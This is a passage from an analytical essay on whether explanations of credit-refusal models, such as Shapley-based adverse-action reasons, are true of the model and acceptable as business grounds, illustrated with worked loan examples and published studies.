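In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) propose a way to find the principal reasons for refusing credit when a model is too complicated for a scorecard. They worked in model risk at Wells Fargo, a large US bank that later applied for a patent on the procedure. The procedure assumes that a model predicts each applicant's probability of default and that the bank refuses anyone whose predicted probability is above a threshold.

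The bank first picks a reference point, a set of facts that the model would approve. It then calculates the difference between the rejected applicant's score and the reference's score, and divides it among the factors. The factors with the largest shares become the reasons. The scores are log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of default.

Dividing the difference is easy if the model simply adds up weighted factors. Each factor's share is its weight times the gap between the applicant and the reference. If two factors interact, the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other, and Nair and colleagues take an average. Let the applicant's values be u₁ and u₂ and the reference's values be r₁ and r₂. The share of the first factor is

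E₁ = ½{[f(u₁, u₂) − f(r₁, u₂)] + [f(u₁, r₂) − f(r₁, r₂)]}

The first bracket is the effect of changing factor 1 while factor 2 has the applicant's value, and the second is the effect of the same change while factor 2 has the reference's value. With more factors, the procedure averages each factor's effect over every order in which the factors could switch from the reference's values to the applicant's. This procedure, called Baseline Shapley, compares the applicant with one chosen point, while the SHAP figures for A compare the applicant with a whole population. For K factors, it can take 2ᴷ evaluations of the model.

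Nair and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on simulated credit card data for 50,000 customers, with ten factors and a refusal threshold of 25%. Their reference has the 75th-percentile value of each factor and a predicted default risk of 1.6%. One rejected applicant has a risk of 29.4%. Credit age, the time since the applicant's first credit product, accounts for 59.5% of the difference, and the number of credit inquiries in the past 12 months for 31.2%. (An inquiry is a lender's request for the applicant's credit history.)

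The bank also has to decide what counts as one factor. A second applicant has a risk of 85.8%. If the ten factors are counted separately, the largest shares go to the number of accounts at least 30 days overdue (31.3%) and the total amount overdue (28.9%), followed by credit age (26.5%). A two-reason notice would then give nearly the same reason twice and leave out credit age. Nair and colleagues therefore merge closely correlated factors into groups. Overdue debt then gets 75.7% and credit age 30.2%, with small negative shares for the rest, so a two-reason notice would name both.

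Grouping facts also makes an explanation less specific. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that a large share for a group of facts about revolving credit doesn't show whether the applicant had used too much of the available credit, owed too much or had too low a limit. Regulation B requires specific reasons, so the bank would still have to decide which of these to name.

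### Choosing the reference

Shanklin and colleagues prove that naming the factors with the largest shares is equivalent to maximising a particular measure of faithfulness. For notices of a fixed length, the measure replaces random groups of factors with the reference's values and checks whether the score falls further when the group includes more of the factors on the notice. The procedure therefore assumes a view of what makes a notice faithful. Shanklin and colleagues examine two parts of that view, the reference and the treatment of factors that act together.

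They conclude that a reference close to the pass mark is better suited to this setting. A notice has to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it. One of the two official methods takes its reference from applicants at or slightly above the minimum passing score. Congress also wanted notices to educate applicants, which means showing them where they fell short of the requirements rather than how they differ from an excellent customer. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference, but their demonstration doesn't use one.

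By the paper's own figures, the applicant with a risk of 29.4% missed the threshold by about 0.22 in log-odds, but the procedure divided up a difference of 3.24, more than fourteen times as large. The applicant's three recent inquiries contributed 1.01 of that. If each inquiry counts about equally, which fits the nearly straight line in the paper's plot, one fewer might have been enough for approval. The applicant would not learn this from a notice that lists credit age first.

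In the four-fact loan model, the choice of reference can even bring back the reason that was wrong for A. Baseline Shapley gives A's four facts these shares under three different references, all of whom the model approves:

| Reference | D | L | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant with none of the four facts | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Applicant with a late payment only | 5/12 | −1/4 | 5/12 | 5/12 |
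| Applicant like A but at an unlisted postcode | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With the second reference, debt ties for the largest share. The reference has a late payment and A doesn't, so some of the orders create an imaginary applicant with both the late payment and A's high debt, whom the model would deny. The shares still add up to exactly 1. A lender that preferred not to mention postcodes could use this reference, put "high debt" on the notice and support it with correct arithmetic. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* argues that, in general, an exact total does not show that the reference was appropriate.

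This reference is also close to the pass mark, since one more adverse fact, high debt, would lead to a denial. So closeness alone is not enough of a safeguard. Shanklin and colleagues more fully recommend a reference that is near the boundary and in the direction of the rejected applicant. That rules out this reference and favours someone like A at an unlisted postcode. But an approved applicant who differs from A only by having lived longer at the address is just as near, and using them as the reference would give the whole share to S.

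Nair and colleagues also see practical difficulties with using the nearest approved point as the reference. The approval boundary is estimated from data, and a bank that uses a different reference for each person may find it hard to explain its reasons to several customers at once. Some facts are also easier for applicants to change than others, so the nearest point may not be the easiest to reach.

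### Factors that act together

The setting is less helpful for deciding how an explanation should treat joint effects. Shanklin and colleagues describe an applicant whose short credit history and high use of available credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, though neither does so alone. Missed payments add 3, and credit inquiries add 2.5. Baseline Shapley assigns 2 to each of the interacting factors, so a notice with two reasons would list the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either of the interacting factors would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the credit bureau had misreported how much credit the applicant was using, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check.

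There is still a case for splitting an effect between factors, because this avoids counting it twice. The bank also couldn't simply rank factors by what happens when each changes alone. If a penalty applies when either of two facts is adverse, and an applicant has both, changing one leaves the penalty in place, so both facts would get zero. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to use the Shapley ranking for notices has to argue that shares of responsibility should decide what applicants learn. The official interpretation doesn't require this, since a notice need not say how much each factor counted.

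B's application has both properties, because each pair of facts counts only in combination and either pair is enough. When the baseline is an applicant with none of the four facts, Baseline Shapley gives each fact a share of ¼. All six possible two-reason notices therefore tie, including the two drafts, even though two of the six pass sufficiency and the other four pass comprehensiveness. The lender can avoid the choice by listing all four facts, the most the CFPB thinks likely to help. A bank whose model uses hundreds of features usually can't do that, and has to decide whether its notice means "these were enough" or "without these we would have approved you".

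## True of the model and acceptable to the business: two separate judgements

Suppose the lender decides what its notices mean and then ensures that they are all true. A receives a letter giving "listed postcode and a short time at the address" as the reasons for the denial. The letter describes the model correctly, but no sensible lending manager would want to defend a denial made for those reasons.

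The letter has machine-level validity, another name for soundness, but lacks business-level validity, which requires the stated reason to be a correct, lawful and sensible ground for the decision in the field the model serves. Martens and colleagues draw the same distinction in credit scoring, between "why did the system deny me credit" and "why am I not credit-worthy". They add that even data scientists with experience of causal inference have trouble with it.

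### Four notices

Two more applicants complete the example. C has high debt and a late payment, but neither of the other two facts. E has high debt, a late payment and a listed postcode, but has lived at the address for a long time. The model denies both because of the debt and the late payment together. We again assume that people in the listed postcodes repay as reliably as everyone else, so the postcode is a bad reason to refuse anyone.

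| | Acceptable ground | Unacceptable ground |
|---|---|---|
| True of the model | To C: "high debt and a late payment" | To A: "listed postcode and a short time at the address" |
| False of the model | To A: "high debt" | To E: "listed postcode" |

A's two possible notices show that neither kind of validity implies the other, and each notice calls for a different repair. If the lender sends A the true notice, only the model has to change. If it sends "high debt", the notice has to change, and the corrected version will then show the fault in the model. E's notice makes the lender look worse than it was in E's case. A compliance officer who read it might have the postcode taken out of the model. That would help A, but the model would still refuse E.

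US notice rules require machine-level validity, since a lender must give the actual reason, however odd. Business-level validity has several parts, and here too one can hold without another. Martens and colleagues point out that many countries forbid lenders to use gender in credit risk models. Gender would be an unlawful ground there even if it predicted default well.

### What each assessor has to know

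An assessor checking whether A's notice is true needs evidence about this lender's model, such as what it outputs when the postcode changes. Even thirty years' experience in lending can't replace that evidence. Judging whether the postcode is a good ground requires repayment records from the listed postcodes and knowledge of discrimination law. At most, the model can show that the postcode was correlated with default in the training data, not whether the pattern was an accident, whether it still holds or whether the lender may act on it.

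People who know one side well can therefore go wrong on the other. *Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018) describes this happening to both technical and business staff at a large US e-commerce and media company. Passi worked there as a data scientist for six months in 2017, and the study draws on more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of field notes.

One project tried to predict which people with poor or short credit histories would get a car loan. A data scientist noticed that more than 50,000 of the applicants earned over $5,000 a month, decided that these records were probably noise, and proposed fixing the data first. The director of data science and the chief technology officer objected that people with good salaries can also have large debts or a past bankruptcy. The data scientist had read the data correctly but misunderstood the borrowers. If the team had changed the data,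 even a sound explanation of the resulting model would have misrepresented the real market.

### The expert who recognises a familiar reason

Field experts typically err by accepting an explanation because it matches what they already believe. Another project at the same company tried to predict which customers would cancel a paid service. With the better of two models, only about 30% of the flagged customers cancelled. The data scientists presented the results to two business analysts, along with a list of the most important features. Within minutes, both analysts called the results useful. When the director asked whether the results matched the analysts' gut feeling, one of them replied "Definitely!" Performance figures came up once in the hour-long meeting, and nobody inspected any customer accounts.

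One analyst did ask why a feature that the business considered important was missing from the top ten. The project manager answered that the business might already be handling it so well that it no longer predicted cancellations. That may have been true, but if a match counts in the model's favour and a mismatch is explained away, no list of features could count against the model. In a different project, though, business staff judged a model a failure because its results completely matched what they already knew. Whether the results are new to staff is not a test of soundness either.

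Field experts are better at catching bad reasons than at certifying good ones. Their agreement with an explanation is evidence about the model only if the explanation would have been different had the model worked differently. Most loan officers would agree with a lender that wrote "high debt" on every notice, however its model worked. An explanation that surprises experts is more informative. When LIME listed "Posting" as a reason for classifying a message as atheist, anyone could see that something was wrong, although that alone didn't show whether the fault lay in the model or in the explanation.

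Mougan, Kanellos and Gottron (2021), in *Desiderata for Explainable AI in statistical production systems*, draw on machine learning projects at the European Central Bank, though they don't speak for the bank. In their experience, it "helps immensely" in building trust if a model's criteria at least partly reflect what business experts already know. This probably describes accurately how people come to trust models.

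Martens and colleagues define a good explanation as one that fits the recipient's mental model, the picture of the world that the person already has. But they also warn about a doctor who follows flawed advice because the explanation agrees with the doctor's beliefs, even though the model itself does not. That explanation would be good by their definition, so the definition needs soundness as a separate condition.

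### A pilot test or a reason

The car-loan project later stalled over what would count as reassurance. The company's business analysts cared whether an applicant's credit score was above 500, because lenders usually refused people below that. The data scientist trained a neural network to predict this, after removing applicants with scores from 476 to 525, for whom the prediction was hardest. About 76% of the applicants the network predicted to be above 500 actually were.

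The business staff disliked the numbers and wanted to know how the model had reached its results. The director of data science could describe the type of algorithm and how the team had tested it, but not why one customer scored 0.9 and another 0.84. The director hoped for "implicit trust with explicit verification", meaning a pilot test with real lenders. Without an explanation, the business staff did not trust the model enough even to pilot it.

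Each side had a point, but neither a pilot nor an explanation would have established machine-level validity. A pilot shows whether the predictions are useful, but a model can make useful predictions for bad reasons. An explanation would have given the business staff reasons, but they had no way to check those reasons against a neural network.

### Nearly perfect accuracy with the wrong rule

It is hard to prove that a model has learned the wrong reasons if nobody knows the right ones. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, got round this by using invented legal cases that followed a known rule. The rule governs a fictional benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. An applicant has to meet six conditions:

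- be of pension age (60 for a woman, 65 for a man)
- have paid at least four of the last five contributions
- be the patient's spouse
- not be absent from the UK
- have no more than £3,000 in capital
- live less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

Each case contained 12 relevant facts and 52 irrelevant ones. The researchers used two kinds of training data. In one, which they considered more realistic, ineligible applicants could fail several conditions at once. In the other, each failed exactly one. The researchers tested the networks on ordinary cases, where several failures were possible, and then on cases in which all conditions but one were met.

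| Training data | Ordinary cases | Only age in question | Only distance in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 cases, several failures possible | 99.0% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 50,000 cases, several failures possible | 99.8% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 50,000 cases, one failure each | 99.6% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

The second network was almost perfect on ordinary cases but got more than a third of the distance cases wrong. The training data made this possible. A model that knows only four of the six conditions can still score 98.95% on ordinary cases, because someone who fails one of the other two usually fails one of the four as well.

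Steging and colleagues then checked whether SHAP and LIME would reveal the problem. SHAP revealed it for the network trained on 2,400 cases. Gender and patient type were missing from the 20 most influential facts, and distance had about as much influence as the irrelevant facts. But for the network trained on 50,000 cases of the same kind, SHAP showed patient type and distance as highly influential, so the list looked right even though the network was still applying the wrong rule.

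SHAP's list may have been accurate, since the network apparently did use the distance, though not in the way the rule requires. A lawyer who compared the list with the rule would have found the right facts on it and might well have approved the model, much as the business analysts approved theirs. A sound list of influential features can still leave out too much to show whether a model applies the law.

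The special cases did expose the fault, but someone had to know the benefit rule to write them, and someone had to run them through the network. Lenders have no agreed rule for who will repay, so they can write such tests only for the parts of a decision that a law or policy settles.

### Reading a model's reasons as facts about the world

Field experts may judge a model by what they believe about the world. Researchers often do the reverse and draw conclusions about the world from an explanation of a model. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) reviewed 150 business research papers that had used SHAP or LIME. Of these, 42% clearly treated the explanations as findings about the data, for example about what makes hotel guests satisfied, and another 15% were ambiguous. About three quarters of that 42% came from leading journals.

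To see how wrong such readings could be, Ragodos and colleagues invented 5,000 loan applicants and approved or rejected them by a known formula. They trained a neural network, which classified about 86% of new cases correctly, and applied SHAP to it. One approved applicant, "John", is a married 61-year-old with a credit score of 761 and no late payments in the past two years. In the true formula, the credit score matters most and being married helps slightly. SHAP gave John's late-payment record the largest positive contribution and his marriage the largest negative one.

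The result for late payments is less strange than it looks. For a model that simply adds up weighted features, SHAP calculates

share = weight × (applicant's value − average value)

Late payments have a negative weight, and John's difference from the average is also negative because he has fewer of them, so the two multiply to a positive share. SHAP was probably right that a clean record helped John, but this does not mean that late payments improve an applicant's chances. John is also married, and the true weight for marriage is positive, so its share should have been positive too. SHAP gave it a negative share, which suggests that the network had learned something other than the true formula.

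Ragodos and colleagues repeated the exercise on 100 invented datasets under nearly ideal conditions, with unrelated features and no noise. When there were more than 20 features, SHAP's shares generally had the wrong sign more than half the time. The researchers deliberately compared SHAP with the true effects in the data, which it is not meant to measure, so this result doesn't show that SHAP is unsound. Dividing each share by the gap between the applicant and the average, which reverses the multiplication in the formula, helped considerably. In the loan data, it raised the average correlation between SHAP's ranking of the features and the true ranking from about 0 to about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement.

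A better model also improved agreement, but even a network with almost perfect predictions did not give perfect agreement, because many different rules can produce nearly the same predictions. A conclusion about the world is safe only if the explanation is true of the model and the model is true of the world. Ragodos and colleagues recommend that researchers use SHAP and LIME to suggest hypotheses and then test these by other means. This advice also matters outside universities, since Mougan and colleagues report that central bank experts want explanations partly to learn from a model's patterns.

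### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers also disagree about what SHAP should measure. To calculate a feature's share, SHAP needs the model's expected output when only some of the facts are known, so it has to fill in the rest. The interventional method fills them in as if they were unrelated to the known facts. The observational (or conditional) method fills them in from people who have the same known facts.

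The choice can determine which reason a customer sees. A cruder lender, for example, might use a model that denies everyone in a listed postcode and approves everyone else. Half of the applicants live in a listed postcode; all of them rent their homes, and no other applicants do. The application form asks about renting, but the model ignores the answer. For a rejected applicant, the base value is ½ and the output is 1, which leaves ½ to divide between the features.

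| Method | Listed postcode | Renting |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | ½ | 0 |
| Observational | ¼ | ¼ |

With the interventional method, renting gets no credit because the model doesn't use it. With the observational method, learning that someone rents reveals the postcode, so whichever fact comes first gets the whole ½. Averaging over the two orders gives each fact ¼.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises the dispute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional method for almost every purpose, because they think the observational method confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland take the opposite position for risk management. They object that the interventional method runs the model on combinations of feature values that never occur (here, a tenant outside the listed postcodes) and can give implausibly large shares to closely correlated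 features. A third proposal keeps the interventional method but restricts it to realistic combinations.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right method depends on the purpose. In one experiment, they trained a model on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, and ranked each applicant's features by both methods. They then replaced the features with their average values, starting from the top of each ranking. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much faster. This was almost inevitable, because for this type of model a feature's interventional share is exactly the change in the score (in log-odds) from replacing that feature with its average.

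The other experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes, trained a model to predict it, and checked which method found more of the 40. The observational method did better because the type of model they used tends to rely on only a few genes from each correlated group, and the observational method gives some of the credit to the others. That is useful to a biologist deciding which genes to test next, who has little interest in which ones a particular model happened to use.

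The interventional method is better for a refusal notice because A wants to know what this lender's model did. An observational share can mislead a reader who takes it as a claim about the model. It would also suit a lender with something to hide. In the example, it halves the postcode's share so that postcode ties with renting, which looks more respectable in a letter.

The observational method can still help with the business-level judgement. Chen and colleagues built a model that predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The observational method attributed part of the prediction to body mass index, although the model didn't include it. A compliance officer could use the same property to look for signs that a postcode was acting as a proxy for ethnicity. The interventional method can't do this because it gives zero to anything the model leaves out.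 But the data can only show that postcode and ethnicity are linked. Someone who knows the law must judge whether the lender may use the postcode anyway.

### How the French supervisor divides the work

The ACPR, which supervises banks and insurers in France, has tried to match explanations to the people who need them. Dupont, Fliche and Yang (2020), in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, an ACPR discussion document, propose four levels:

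1. Observation: what the algorithm is for and, in outline, how it works.
2. Justification: why it produces a particular result, often in simplified form.
3. Approximation: roughly how the model works, based on explanation methods and an analysis of its structure.
4. Replication: proof that the algorithm works correctly, which requires a line-by-line review of the code and a full analysis of the data and the model's parameters.

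The right level depends on the recipient and on the risk involved.

| Use | Suggested level for each recipient |
|---|---|
| Offering compensation on an insurance claim | customer 1, internal control 2, auditor 3 |
| Filling in an online insurance quote | customer 2, internal control or internal audit 3 |
| Raising alerts for the freezing of assets | analyst who handles the alert 1, internal control 2, auditor 3 |
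| Calculating an institution's solvency margin | management and supervisory bodies 2, validation team 4 |

The levels measure how deep an explanation goes, not whether it is true. "High debt" would have the form of a level 2 explanation for A but would be false. Dupont and colleagues treat accuracy as a separate property that an ideal explanation should have.

They also divide the review of a model into functional and technical validation. Functional validation involves business specialists and senior committees as well as technical staff, and it continues after launch with checks such as counting false alarms. Data specialists carry out technical validation, which covers the data, the training and any later drift in the model's behaviour. This division only loosely resembles the split between business-level and machine-level validity, because much of functional validation concerns performance,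 and a model can meet its targets for a reason that nobody could defend. Auditors are partly responsible for finding discriminatory bias and need a technically accurate explanation to do so, which means they have to make both judgements.

Dupont and colleagues advise firms not to let staff define or formulate an algorithm's explanations, because the wording can stop reflecting the factors that produced the output and so hide the algorithm's deficiencies. A well-meaning loan officer who changed "listed postcode and a short time at the address" to "high debt" in A's notice would be replacing true reasons that the lender could not defend with a false one that sounds respectable. The lender would then be less likely to discover that its model needed fixing.

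*Gouvernance des algorithmes d'intelligence artificielle dans le secteur financier* (Dupont, 2020) summarised 26 written responses to the proposals, from banks, technology suppliers, consultants, trade associations and research institutes. Some respondents thought level 4 unattainable in practice, and some wanted consumers to get at least level 2. Many preferred concrete explanations that fit "common sense" and comply with regulation to technically more faithful ones. This is reasonable if it means putting a true statement into plain words, since few customers could use a table of SHAP values. But in A's case the common-sense explanation does not match how the model reached its decision, and a lender that preferred it would send the notice that says "high debt".

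## The argument that the assessor needs inside knowledge or a trusted source

The "high debt" notice reads as well as a true one would, so A can't find the mistake by reading it more carefully. A needs evidence about the lender's model, and the lender holds nearly all of it. We can generalise A's difficulty into an argument about anyone who has to judge an explanation:

1. Soundness is a relation between an explanation and a model, so judging it takes evidence about the model. The explanation's own persuasiveness is not such evidence.
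2. Without access to the internals, the only such evidence is the model's answers to queries.
3. Those answers leave claims about mechanism open, and in practice many claims about behaviour too.
4. So someone has to examine the internals and be competent to interpret them.
5. An assessor who is not that person has to rely on one who is.

The argument's conclusion is that the assessor needs either inside knowledge of the model or a trustworthy source who has it. This describes A's position well, but each premise needs some qualification, and the conclusion fails for certain models and claims.

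### Why a convincing explanation is not evidence

Bordt and colleagues trained a classifier on breast cancer data until it was 96% accurate, then trained the same classifier on random labels. The second version could not have learned anything about cancer, but someone who saw only the SHAP explanations would have struggled to tell it from the first.

People's explanations of their own choices can be just as uninformative. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenters sometimes secretly swapped the chosen face for the rejected one before asking participants to explain their choice. Many didn't notice and gave reasons for picking the face they had rejected. A later analysis found few systematic differences in wording between these explanations and those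 for real choices. The experimenters knew which explanations were false only because they had a separate record of each choice.

Some technical tests also leave out the model, though less obviously. One test of explanations for image classifiers compares the region an explanation highlights with the object's location. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that this comparison uses the image and the correct answer but not the model. If a classifier recognised boats by the water around them, a sound explanation would highlight the water and get a poor score.

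Reading an explanation can still expose some errors. If the lender had given a late payment as the reason, A would have known that either the notice or the lender's data was wrong. An explanation that contradicts itself is also unsound, whatever the model does. But an explanation without such faults may still be false.

### What an outsider has to go on

An outsider can have evidence other than queries. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) mention that we might believe a model whose workings we can't see because it has generally been right before or because we know something about its training. They are discussing trust in a model's predictions, but similar reasons could support trust in a lender's notices.

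Suppose a consumer group checked 200 of the lender's notices and found them all sound. A would then have a good reason to believe the next one, at least until the lender retrained its model or changed how it wrote notices. But A would be relying on the group, which had to get its evidence from somewhere. A would also rely on others for knowledge of the training, because training data and records are part of the internals, and A has them only if someone with access passes them on. Knowing that the model was a simple scorecard would also help A a great deal, but A would probably have only the lender's word for that.

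Rejected applicants can also pool their decisions and notices, as Bordt and colleagues note. This gives them less information than query access would, because they can't choose which cases to try. If nobody in the group differs from A only in postcode, they can't tell directly from their records how the postcode affected A's decision.

The premise is easier to defend if we limit it to what outsiders can find out for themselves. They can observe the model's answers, but for anything else they rely on other people's word or earlier work.

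### Two programs with the same 16 answers

An outsider with query access could check every behavioural claim about the four-fact loan model with 16 queries, so the argument does not apply to such claims about simple models. For a model with 30 yes/no facts, a complete check would take more than a billion queries, although many individual claims need far fewer.

Claims about mechanism are different, as the two lenders whose differently written rules gave identical answers showed. A more extreme pair of programs shows what can depend on this. The first applies the lender's rule. The second contains no rule, only a stored list of the seven kinds of applicant that the lender denies, each with exactly these adverse facts:

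- D, L
- D, L, P
- D, L, S
- D, L, P, S
- P, S
- D, P, S
- L, P, S

The second program denies credit if the application exactly matches an entry on the list and approves the application otherwise.

The explanation "It weighs debt together with late payments" is true of the first program, which has a step that combines those two facts, but false of the second, which only compares whole applications with stored ones. Both programs give the same answer for all 16 applicants, so an assessor can't tell them apart by querying them. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) makes the same use of a stored table in a debate about consciousness. The table reproduces a system's outputs without sharing its mechanism.

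For a lender using 100 yes/no facts, such a list could need up to 2¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10³⁰, far more than any computer could store. An outsider can therefore rule out a complete list for a large model without looking inside. But many other mechanisms would fit on a computer, and ordinary training can produce ones that are quite different from each other.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, studied ten training runs of a small language model that differed only in their random seed. Each model had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, and all ten were 91% to 99% accurate. The researchers took selected attention heads, which are components that pass information between words, and replaced their outputs with those the same heads produced for another sentence. If the model then gave the other sentence's answer more than 90% of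 the time, they concluded that those heads carried the answer. Two models needed only one head, four needed two, and three needed three. In the remaining model, the smallest set the researchers found had five heads.

These models were about equally accurate but, unlike the two programs, did not give identical answers. He and colleagues also built two networks that are harder to tell apart by their answers. One feeds signals back into itself, and the other passes them along a chain. If a tester sets the input and reads the output after one particular delay, no number of trials can distinguish them. Recording a single unit inside the network gives odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the correct one after about 17 trials.

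Outside tests can still refute some claims about mechanism. Šekrst and Geld recall Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask Hans questions whose answers they didn't know, and Hans failed. The horse had been reading the questioners' posture. Pfungst could refute the claim that Hans did arithmetic without looking inside him, because if it were true, Hans would have answered correctly even when the questioner didn't know the answer.

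### Whether a hidden difference matters

For some purposes, a difference between two programs doesn't matter if no query reveals it. A may only want to know whether paying off the debt would lead to approval, and it would not under either program. A lender that can establish only what its model does would be wise to limit its claims to what the model does.

The difference can matter when the inputs change. Suppose that someone with high debt and a late payment leaves the postcode blank. The first program can still deny the application because the debt and late payment are enough. The second finds no entry with a blank postcode and approves it. The programs were indistinguishable only on complete applications, so a tester who thought of leaving the postcode blank would have told them apart. But nobody can test a large model in advance on everything that users will later send.

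It also matters when someone changes the model. Suppose a regulator orders the lender to stop using postcodes. An engineer can delete the test for P and S from the first program, which reduces the number of denied applicants from 7 to 4. In the second, the obvious change is to cross the postcode out of every entry and compare only the other three facts. The program would then deny everyone with a short time at their address, as well as everyone with high debt and a late payment. Denials would rise to 10. An engineer could make the same mistake in the first program by deleting only P, but would be more likely to notice that S now led to a denial by itself.

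In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two neural networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so the picture shows everything the network does. One network came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary experiment, and the other from standard training. The evolved network was much better organised internally, and the researchers could vary the image's underlying features much more successfully by changing its weights. They hypothesise that disorganised internals also make large models worse at handling unfamiliar problems and learning new things.

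The mechanism can also matter for responsibility. If the lender's program tests for P and S, an investigator can ask someone at the lender to defend that test. If the program uses the stored list instead, it contains no reason for any entry. If someone compiled the list from the past decisions of a clerk who distrusted certain neighbourhoods, that distrust is part of why the lender refused A. An investigator would need the records behind the list to discover this.

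### Whether anyone can interpret the internals

Examining the internals of the two loan programs means reading a few lines of code. With a large neural network, even the developers can't read the reasons for its outputs from the weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's own at each layer. To check this, someone first has to work out which of the model's numbers correspond to which step of the explanation.

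The person who interprets a model's internals may find more than one explanation that fits them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a very small network on a simple logical task and found several incompatible explanations that all passed the standard tests perfectly. So even if the argument is right that someone has to interpret the internals, it may be that nobody can yet do so well enough. In that case the assessor has no qualified person to rely on and can honestly conclude only that nobody knows whether the explanation is sound.

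Bordt and colleagues go further, arguing that even an expert who studied a complicated model closely could not find the unique true reason for its decision, because there generally isn't one. This is convincing for questions that have several defensible answers, such as how much each feature contributed, but less convincing for narrower claims. For example, whether a loan program contains a step that combines debt with late payments has one answer, and anyone who can read the code can find it.

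A cryptographic proof may also remove the need for an expert, since it can let an assessor verify some claims about a secret model without reading it or trusting someone who has.

### What relying on someone else involves

An assessor has to rely on an expert only if they must reach a verdict. A could decline to believe the notice. A regulator could go further and forbid the model. Bordt and colleagues conclude that anyone unwilling to give the provider any discretion would have to ban opaque models and require ones that people can interpret directly. But Jacovi and Goldberg warn that somebody also has to verify the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable". Researchers had described attention mechanisms, which weight different parts of a text, that way before later work cast doubt on the claim.

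*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) argues that trust may always be necessary, even with complete knowledge, perfect communication and aligned incentives. The paper treats explaining as a search through what the explainer and the recipient know, and finds that explaining can become harder when the explainer knows more. A's situation is worse than this ideal because the lender may prefer that A not understand.

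Relying on experts can also fail. A commission of experts had apparently verified Clever Hans's performance before Pfungst exposed the trick. Many recipients of explanations also currently have no expert to turn to. Martens and colleagues observe that users have to judge the quality of explanations themselves, and favour proposals that would make developers disclose the risks to regulators in advance.

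Philosophers of science disagree about whether such an expert has to exist. According to Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, Koskinen's account of trust in science requires someone who can explain, on request, the criteria behind individual classifications. Peters agrees that science depends on trust between people, but thinks that people can take responsibility for opaque systems too, and objects that Koskinen overlooks similarities between human and AI opacity. Peters may well be right about a classifier's results, because a scientist could take responsibility for them after thorough testing without knowing why the classifier labeled a particular sample as it did. But that scientist could not vouch for an explanation of that classification.

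### Validating outcomes instead of explanations

If we can trust well-tested results, perhaps we don't need to check explanations. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, argue that regulators should put more weight on validation, by which they mean ensuring that a system's outputs are reliable, consistent and robust. Explanations can create an illusion of understanding and make people trust wrong recommendations, and good ones may be expensive or unavailable. The paper proposes testing before and after a system goes into use, with independent bodies to evaluate high-risk systems. It sorts systems into four groups:

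| | Explainable | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Reliable and interpretable, such as linear regression in inventory management | Reliable but inscrutable, such as many deep learning systems |
| Not valid | Interpretable but not fully tested, so suitable for exploration and development | Unreliable and inscrutable, so in need of strict controls or even a ban |

Patients mainly need the right diagnosis, so they may reasonably choose an accurate diagnostic tool that nobody can explain over a less accurate one that comes with reasons.

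Lending is harder to validate this way, because the lender sees which of its borrowers repay but never sees whether A, who was denied a loan, would have repaid. Even a complete record of outcomes would not distinguish the two loan programs, since they approve and deny the same people, and it would not test the notices either. The four groups also don't include a separate category for a reliable system whose explanations are clear but false.

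Validation also addresses a different question from A's. Jacovi and Goldberg stress that the recipient wants to understand the decision process rather than to be persuaded that the decision was correct. A might accept that the model is right 95% of the time and still want to know whether this refusal was one of the mistakes. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to contest certain fully automated decisions. Bordt and colleagues point out that an explanation helps someone contest a decision, or succeed next time, only if it is true. If A doesn't know that the postcode affected the refusal, A has no reason to question whether it should have.

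Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel accept much of this argument. They describe validation and explanation as complementary and write that validation must not become an excuse for keeping systems opaque. In their credit example, a flawed system penalises certain groups, and without explanations nobody can identify or challenge the source of the bias.

Bordt and colleagues make a sharper case for ignoring the provider's explanations. They argue that an examiner who can query the model should test its decisions directly, for instance by comparing how it treats different groups. The examiner then doesn't need the lender's notices, but A still needs a reason. The examiner can find a true one by changing A's facts one at a time, without seeing the lender's rule.

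## What can be checked by querying the model from outside

An examiner who can change A's facts one at a time will soon find that the postcode mattered. A has only one denial and one notice. A can confirm that the stated reason applies, because A has high debt, and that it fits the outcome, because lenders do refuse people over debt, but these checks don't reveal that the notice is unsound.

### One decision and one explanation

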